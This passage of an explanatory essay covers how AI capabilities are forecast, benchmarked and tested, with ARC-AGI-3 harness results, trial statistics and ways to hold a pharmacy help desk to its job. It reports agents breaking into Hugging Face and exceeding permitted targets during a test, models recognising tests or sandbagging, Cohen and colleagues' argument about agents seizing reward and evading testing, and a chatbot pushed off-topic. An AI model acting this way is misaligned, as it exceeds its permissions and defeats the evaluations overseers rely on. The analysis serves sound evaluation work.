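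Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on unseen questions in three tests, each harder than the last. The first used questions from tasks that were in the training data, the second used tasks that were left out of it, and the third used benchmarks that were left out. They compared the results with those of two assessors that worked from the question text instead of the demand levels. One was a language model fine-tuned for this purpose, and the other used a simple numerical summary of the words. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Both are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones.

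| Assessor based on | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| A further-trained language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| A summary of the words | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked questions no better than the trained language model did. Their relative performance improved as the material became less familiar, while the assessor based on words ended up slightly worse than guessing. This is good evidence that the scales capture something that carries over between tests.

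The results differ between kinds of models, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on withheld benchmarks. For o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and most of the other reasoning models had falls nearly as large. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of suitable questions. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and few of the questions were hard enough for o1, which answered 84% of the battery correctly. They expect a more varied battery to make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this.

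The problem is probably worse for newer models. An assessor learns from failures, and a 2026 model may fail too few of these questions for the assessor to learn much. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and those most similar to today's models had the largest falls.

A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Microsoft's summary gives a forecasting accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Accuracy usually means the share of correct forecasts, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC, although the figure happens to match GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks in the earlier version. The summary also mentions GPT-5's gains in reasoning, but not how well anyone could forecast its successes. Nobody seems to have published a forecasting test of this kind for a model released in 2026.

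### What an AUROC of 0.75 would be worth to the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy has an assessor that ranks help-desk conversations by risk with an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose also that 10 of the 10,000 conversations about medicines each month contain dangerous advice. A pharmacist could read the riskiest conversations before the answers go out. If the risk scores of dangerous and harmless conversations form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 puts their centres about 0.95 standard deviations apart. The workload follows from that:

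- Reading the riskiest 2,000 conversations would catch between five and six of the ten dangerous ones. Reading 2,000 at random would catch two.
- To catch nine of the ten on average, the pharmacist would have to read about 6,300.
- To catch 99% of dangerous conversations over the long run, the pharmacist would have to read more than 9,000 a month.

So the assessor would help the pharmacist decide what to read first, but it wouldn't lower the risk enough to justify skipping the rest. If the pharmacist stopped after the riskiest 2,000, about one in 1,750 of the other 8,000 would still give dangerous advice, compared with one in 1,000 with no assessor.

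The forecast probabilities would be even less help in showing that the help desk is safe enough. On withheld benchmarks, their average calibration error was nearly four percentage points. That error hardly matters when choosing between a model that should succeed 60% of the time and one that should succeed 80% of the time. But the pharmacy is worried about dangerous answers in 0.1% of conversations, and it can't use forecasts with that much error to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 1%.

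ADeLe could be useful earlier, before the pharmacy starts selling the injections. Staff could write 200 questions that customers might ask and have a model rate the abilities each one demands. If many of the questions needed more medical knowledge than the help desk's model has, the pharmacy would have good reason to send those questions to a person. If the help desk's model appeared to meet the demands, the pharmacy would still need to run a proper trial before relying on it.

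Even the figure of 0.75 may be too high for real use, because the withheld benchmarks were still collections of exam questions. A message from a worried customer who misspells the name of a drug differs more from an exam question than one exam differs from another. The assessors also forecast only whether an answer will be correct, not whether a wrong answer will be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses.

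The demand ratings can also reduce the number of questions needed to test a model on a known task. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to pick a small but varied sample of questions from a benchmark. Running a model on 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, was enough to estimate its score on the whole exam with an average error of 2.9 percentage points. The pharmacy could choose old conversations for expert review in the same way to get a quick estimate of overall quality, but an error of about three points is again too large for counting rare dangerous answers.

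### Whether benchmark scores share a common factor

If all of a model's abilities rose and fell together, a single score would be enough for forecasting. Krakauer, and Ilić and Gignac before him, found strong common factors, which suggest that something like this happens. But a 2023 study found three factors behind language models' scores: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhou and colleagues think such results keep changing because the population of models does. It changes much faster than the human population, so a few months of releases can alter which abilities appear to go together.

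Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles don't support the idea of a single underlying ability. Adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, mostly increased models' knowledge. Training models to reason at length improved their logic and, more surprisingly, their grasp of what other people think, even in small models that knew relatively little. A small reasoning model could therefore score higher than a large ordinary one on some ability scales and lower on others.

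*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, looks for a common factor in a larger set of benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, accounted for about half the variation. All its main weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks.

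The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and GPT-5 was at the low end.

A figure of one half leaves much room for differences between tasks, though some of the other half is noise. The figure may also be too high, because many models had no scores on many of the tests, and the analysis filled the gaps with the scores of similar models. In a separate comparison of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. It warned that including models released years apart inflates such correlations.

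### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this common ranking and combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the technique. Few models have been run on every benchmark, so the index relies on models that were run on more than one. If some models were run on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and the index can then compare models that were run on only one of the two.

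Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI uses benchmark results to estimate each model's capability, *C*, and each benchmark's difficulty, *D*, and slope, α. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

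The scores are meaningful only relative to two values that Epoch AI chose, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that a model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it, because each new result changes the other estimates. The scores are also uncertain; Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November 2026, at 174, according to the *Epoch Brief* newsletter of November 11. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. By the formula, a model with a score of 174 should get about 91% on WeirdML, compared with about 87% for a model with a score of 169. Both models should score above 99% on ARC-AGI, so that test can no longer distinguish between them.

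According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises five points in a little over four months. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

### Why a common factor doesn't make a model even

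A strong common factor tells us that models which do better than others on one test tend to do better on the rest. It doesn't tell us that any one model does equally well on different tasks. Suppose a pharmacy tests three models on three parts of the help desk's work and gets these percentages:

| Model | Summarising a leaflet | Checking an order | Spotting a dangerous combination |
|---|---|---|---|
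| A | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 40 |

The scores on any two tasks are perfectly correlated, and a single factor accounts for all the variation between the models. Model C scores highest on every task but still misses most of the dangerous combinations. A correlation compares each model's score with the average for the task, so it doesn't show that all three models do poorly on one of the tasks.

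The ECI allows for this by giving every benchmark its own difficulty, but someone has to test several models on a task before its difficulty is known. Once the pharmacy had results for A, B and C, it could make a reasonable guess at how a fourth model would do on the same three tasks. But it couldn't use a model's ECI to predict how that model would do on a fourth, untested task. ADeLe goes further by estimating how hard a question will be from the question itself.

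Two models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index using only mathematics, software or cybersecurity tests, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. A specialised model may have a low overall ECI and still be excellent in its own field.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. One research group's tasks are a small sample of the world's work, but the result suggests that a record ECI score is not enough to show that a model can do a particular job.

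A model with a higher benchmark score may also be better at tasks nobody has tested, depending on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's analysis of principal components describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. A higher-scoring model would write better letters to insurers in a deep world, but in a contingent world it would do so only if developers had trained it on something similar.

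Benchmark scores would look much the same whether models' skills improve together because they share an underlying ability or because developers happen to train for many skills at once. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this explanation, though such training might improve performance elsewhere too. Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find an unusual task that no developer has prepared for and check whether models' scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

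## Whether test results show the most a system can do

ADeLe's forecasts and the Epoch Capabilities Index both start from a model's scores, and a score can be too low because of how someone ran the test. Suppose the pharmacy gives its help desk 100 questions about blood thinners and it answers 60 correctly. It can clearly answer those 60, but the 40 failures are harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have forgotten to connect the reference table or set the length limit too low for full answers. If fixing these faults raises the score to 75, the first score was too low, but 75 may still not be the most the model can do.

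A test usually gives a lower limit on what a system can do. That is often enough for a buyer who wants to know that a help-desk system does at least this well in the setup the shop will use. An upper limit matters when someone wants to rule out a capability, such as breaking into a computer network. The evidence for an upper limit is a record of failed attempts, which is weak evidence unless the testers tried hard to make the system succeed. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes better prompts, extra tools and further training.

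A success can also be misleading, because the model may have seen the answer in training or the harness may have done the difficult part. ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100% on its public puzzle games by replaying the moves of human players. A success therefore proves that the model and harness together did the task, and a tester has to examine how they did it to see how much the model contributed.

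### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another, which is the clearest recent case of a score that depended on the setup. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design of the games, which applies Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win a series of levels that get harder.

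The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that a player needs only basic notions, such as that objects persist and fall. They made 25 of the 135 games public and kept the rest private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. They did this because they believe newer models had learned the format of the earlier ARC puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

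The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and a system finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. The total score is the average over all games. A system that uses fewer actions than people slightly raises its score for a level, but no game can count for more than 100%.

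A system that won every game but used twice as many actions as people would therefore score 25%, so the total is not the share of games a system can win. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a run when the system has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. This barely changes the score, since a level finished at that point would earn only about 4%. But a system that would have finished later is recorded as failing the level, so the result doesn't show whether it could have finished at all.

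The human result also depends on how it is counted. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to a full score

The best commercial model scored 0.5% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. Two newer models did no better that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, a model had scored 100%. The table gives scores on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and on the "provider adapter", which uses features the model's developer offers.

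| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The October and November figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, at about 80%.

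In July, OpenAI found why the harness made so much difference. Its models write out private reasoning before each reply, and the standard harness deleted that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

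Astra's results follow the same pattern. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, and it scored 35.2% with reasoning off, twice its score at low effort. On the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and every run cost less than the cheapest run on the standard harness. A tester who tried only low effort on the standard harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score at least 96.7%.

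The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists both in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra, from the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared these figures, and says the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

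### Which figure describes the model

Commentators tend to treat the lower figure as the model's own. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on a Chinese business site, argues that 62.7% is closer to what the single model can do and that 99.9% measures an optimised system. TNW similarly says that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model.

The standard harness is also software, and someone chose to make it discard the model's reasoning. No setup tests the model alone, because a model can't play a game without a harness. TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, so customers can buy the system that scored 99.9%. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do, provided that the adapter didn't play the game for it.

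In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. By this rule, a tester may keep a model's reasoning but may not supply strategies for grid games.

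An early experiment supports the rule. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness. A harness full of advice can greatly raise a model's score on games where the advice applies, and that score then reflects the designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

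ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they serve different purposes. The standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should manage even with that handicap. The standard harness also remains useful now that the adapter scores are saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor by 7.6 points on the standard harness and by 0.1 points on the adapter, where it had no room to do better.

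The foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove that a system was an AGI. It repeated this after Astra's result, explaining that the games have a narrow format, rules that never change, and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. Astra did beat people by the foundation's measure, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive, but thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. Even a score of 100% is only a lower limit on what the model can do, because the test contained no harder tasks for it to fail.

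### How much elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of such gains. It reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and picking the best of several answers, and compares them by how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched the effect of using more than five times as much, and some more than twenty times.

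Those figures describe models from before 2024, and developers have since built some of the techniques into the models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem in steps, began as a technique outsiders used on GPT-3. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to work this way unprompted. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper expects other general ideas from harnesses to be built into models too. However, the results from 2026 don't show that elicitation adds less to newer models.

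GPT-5.6 Sol is the best-documented example. OpenAI's two settings roughly tripled its score on the public games, to 38.3%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that then raised the score to 95.35% without changing the model's parameters. The harness has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%.

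The people who produced these results knew what ARC-AGI-3 games were like, so by Chollet's rule the results don't measure general intelligence. They still matter for judging what a model could be made to do, because a criminal who wants to break into a bank's network has no reason to avoid building a harness for that task.

Smaller models can gain a great deal too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC Prize entry built on an open model that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card. His agents tried short bursts of actions and saved what they learned in files, including confirmed rules and rejected ideas. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness, although the two scores may not come from the same games. Frieder attributes the result to many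 separate design and training choices, none of them decisive. If he is right, a tester who tries one improvement and sees little change has learned little about the most the system can do.

Sometimes an almost trivial obstacle keeps a score low. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a small open model that scored 7.9% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On 93% of them, it got stuck in a loop until it ran out of space. After Astra edited 0.016% of the model's parameters, the score rose to 48.1%. This sixfold rise did not show a gain in mathematical ability, because the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52% with its long-form reasoning switched off, which is how its makers ship it. When Astra made similar edits to a Google model that rarely got stuck, that model's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

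Elicitation can raise a system's score a lot when something is blocking an ability, but very little when the ability isn't there. A tester can't tell which is the case from a low score alone, or from another summary figure such as the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

Running a test repeatedly and keeping the best result is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it exaggerates how reliably the model does it. Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which their system had scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score for each. A system that wins a game half the time will win at least one of two attempts 75% of the time. TNW quotes Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University, who call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until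 the score improves. Their complaint is fair if the company advertises the result as ordinary performance. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should rerun tests in this way and disclose having done so.

### What 300 trials can rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 help-desk conversations at random from the work the system will do and finds no dangerous answers. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, by the same calculation the pharmacy used for its interaction checker, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. One failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

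This calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the evaluator asks each of 30 questions ten times, and the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the evaluator has 30 independent trials, not 300. Those trials can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

The result also holds only for tasks drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose that after the clean test, one conversation in ten is about weight-loss injections, which none of the 300 trials covered. If the help desk got all of those wrong and failed 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

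OpenAI reported no failures for Astra on one such test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. That is a large difference, but how low a failure rate Astra's result establishes depends on the number of trials. Thirty trials without a failure would still be consistent with a rate of nearly 10%, and 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra omitted the number of test items for another measure, the rate at which the model makes up facts.

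The same arithmetic applies when the evaluator hopes to see a model fail. Suppose the model tries 300 times to break into a well-defended computer and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be 0.5%, since a model with that rate has a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row. At that rate, an attacker who let the model try 1,000 times would have a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once.

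Attackers also look for a method that works and then use it every time, rather than choosing methods at random. More trials of the evaluator's own method can't show what would happen with a better one. Without the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 could have failed the same game thousands of times, and the evaluator would have become very confident of a limit that held for only one way of running the model.

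### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A scenario with an invented company and a conveniently unlocked safe doesn't look much like ordinary work, and training data drawn from a large part of the internet includes a lot of text about how people test AI. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

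A model might follow the rules only when someone appears to be checking, and so behave better in the test than in use. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so that its abilities look weaker than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about, and thinks the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

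Suppose the model recognised 270 of the 300 clean trials as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, so the limit goes back up to about 9.5%. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised. Using real customers' messages instead of invented ones should help, since they give the model fewer signs of a test, but an evaluator can't stage a real attack on a hospital to make a test convincing.

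### Systems that nobody can safely test

Cohen and colleagues built a broader argument on this problem in *Science* in 2024. They were writing about agents that developers train to pursue rewards over long periods, and they reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind may be able to secure more reward by taking control of the process that hands it out, and by stopping people from interfering.
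2. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to do this, the test itself is dangerous.
3. If the test offers only a pretend opportunity, a capable agent may recognise that and behave well until the opportunity is real.
4. So a test of such an agent is either unsafe or uninformative.

They concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them. They thought regulators would have to identify these agents in advance, by the training method and the amount of computing power used, because tests after training would come too late.

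The break-in at Hugging Face shows that the danger in the second step is real, since the damage happened during a test. It supports the full argument less well, because the agents were caught and OpenAI could build a new test from the episode. The third step requires an agent that recognises nearly every pretend opportunity. A model that recognises most tests but not all will sometimes reveal how it behaves when it thinks an opportunity is real, so the dilemma is serious only near the top of the range of ability. The argument also applies mainly to long-running agents. It has little bearing on a help desk that answers one message at a time, although the same model may power a long-running agent elsewhere.

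One reply from people who want to keep relying on tests is that developers can leave a safety margin by adding protections while a model is still well below the level they consider dangerous. The margin has to cover any gains from later elicitation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that these can be large. Suppose the danger level had been 50% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and a cautious regulator had required protections at 25%. Sol's official score of 13.3% would have fallen below that threshold, and a new harness would then have raised the same model's score to 95%.

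Testers can also repeat their tests during training and after release. If a model's abilities grow gradually, an early version may show a bad tendency before it has the skill to hide it. Retesting after release also catches gains from new harnesses, which an evaluator can't foresee. But scores can rise sharply between tests. OpenAI's best score on the standard harness went from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, so twice-yearly tests could have missed everything in between.

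Staged release would give a model the same supervised start as a newly qualified pharmacist. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist approve the first 300 answers, then check a sample of the next 3,000. This tests the model on real work, so it avoids many of the problems with artificial tests, at least until the work changes. It doesn't answer Cohen and colleagues' third step, because an agent waiting for a real opportunity could behave well through all the early stages and misbehave only once it has the permissions it needs.

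Monitoring a system in use can find failures that no test produced. Developers can cite it alongside test results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Monitoring works best when mistakes are visible and someone can undo them. If a pharmacy's AI help desk starts recommending the wrong dose of a drug, a pharmacist who reads the logs every evening can switch it off and phone that day's customers. The call comes too late for a customer who has already taken a fatal dose, and monitoring would do little against an agent that could avoid or disable the monitor.

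## Whether a general model can be held to a stated range of uses

A monitor catches a mistake only after the system has made it. The pharmacy could prevent some mistakes by holding its help desk to a stated range of uses. This is a compromise between buying a narrow tool and trusting a general one. The pharmacy keeps the general-purpose model, which copes with misspelt drug names and rambling customers, but has to test it only within the stated range, so it matters much less that nobody can test a model for everything. The compromise fails if customers can easily get the system to leave the range.

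### Operating conditions for cars and for models

Makers of self-driving cars already design each car for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The domain can restrict weather, place, time of day and type of road, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

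According to University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the maker must then show that the car can drive safely within the conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. If the maker can't show this, it may have to narrow the conditions further. A "level 5" car, by contrast, can drive anywhere, so its domain is unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. OpenAI's phrase "anything you can do on a computer" describes a domain of that kind.

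*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes writing an operational design domain for each intended use of a general model. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than approving vehicles in general. On this view, insisting that a model first be evaluated for every conceivable task would be unproductive.

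Her template has five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the personal characteristics that may put some people at greater risk, and the assets to protect. Assessors use these to list hazards, then rate each hazard's severity and likelihood. For the help desk, one hazard would be a wrong dose for a customer whose first language isn't English. The severity is fairly easy to grade. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood as an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The pharmacy can therefore use the template to identify what to measure, but measuring it is still difficult.

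Writing one assessment per use also takes a lot of work. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, built a safety test for a single use, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. They wrote 43,090 test prompts, mostly by filling in templates, and covered seven of the 13 kinds of hazard they had identified. They warned readers not to use this first version to judge whether a system was safe.

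The comparison with cars is weak because a car can measure its speed, its position and the daylight, and nothing a passenger says changes those readings. The help desk has to judge whether a message is within its domain from the message itself, which may be written to mislead it. A car is also likely to drive badly outside its domain, whereas a general model may do excellent work outside its stated job, so the pharmacy can't tell from the quality of the answers that the model has left its domain.

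### What a safety case covers

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how developers of the most capable models could argue that a system is safe enough within stated conditions. A safety case sets an objective, such as keeping the risk of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. It gives arguments and evidence that the system meets the objective, and states the scope, or range of conditions, in which the arguments hold.

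The scope describes the system, its safeguards and who will have access to it. It also covers which later changes the case already allows for, when the case expires, and which uses it excludes, such as medical diagnosis. If a pharmacy's supplier had excluded diagnosis, the pharmacy would need its own argument before letting the help desk interpret symptoms.

In a worked example, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected gains from better prompts and harnesses, after which the developer must write a new case. Actual gains could exceed that allowance before the year ends, since new harnesses can bring gains as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

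Developers release today's models for open-ended use, and a safety case can cover such a release by arguing that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe however people use it. This argument requires no list of uses, but it fails once the model has dangerous abilities. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are effective or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and researchers don't yet know how to establish either reliably for much more capable systems. No one can assess every possible risk scenario separately, either. Buhl and colleagues therefore think developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release.

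They don't treat this as certain. Methods of assessing and reducing risk might improve fast enough to keep the scope broad, which they think would benefit both developers and society because people could use the systems for more things.

### Instructions to the model

The pharmacy can limit its help desk by instructing the model, filtering the messages, restricting the system's tools and permissions, or choosing a model that lacks the unwanted ability.

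Instructions are the easiest limit to set. The pharmacy writes a page of text that the model receives before every conversation, stating its job and what to refuse. The model can still do other things, though, and customers can sometimes get it to do them. In *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, McLaughlin and Holmes report that the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing company Gap after someone got Gap's shopping chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany.

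Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OFFTOPICEVAL*, measured how often this kind of limit fails. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each set of instructions gave the assistant's job, the requests to accept and refuse, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply for anything out of scope, and examples. In English, each assistant received three kinds of message:

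- **Questions within its job.** There were 50 of these for each assistant. ChatGPT-5 wrote them and three people checked them.
- **Plain off-topic questions.** These were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, and were the same for every assistant.
- **Disguised off-topic questions.** A language model rewrote the same 3,351 questions to look like part of the assistant's job. For the medical scheduler, a problem in algebra might become a question about a clinic's timetable.

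A second language model compared the disguised questions with the originals and found the same underlying question in about 98.5% of cases. Lei and colleagues combined the results into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of job questions answered and the average refusal rate for the two kinds of off-topic question. An assistant therefore scores zero if it refuses every question or refuses none.

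They tested 20 open models, which anyone can download, and six that companies keep closed. These are the English results in percent for the closed models and seven of the open ones:

| Model | Job questions answered | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97 |
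| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60 |
| *Open* | | | | |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 78 |
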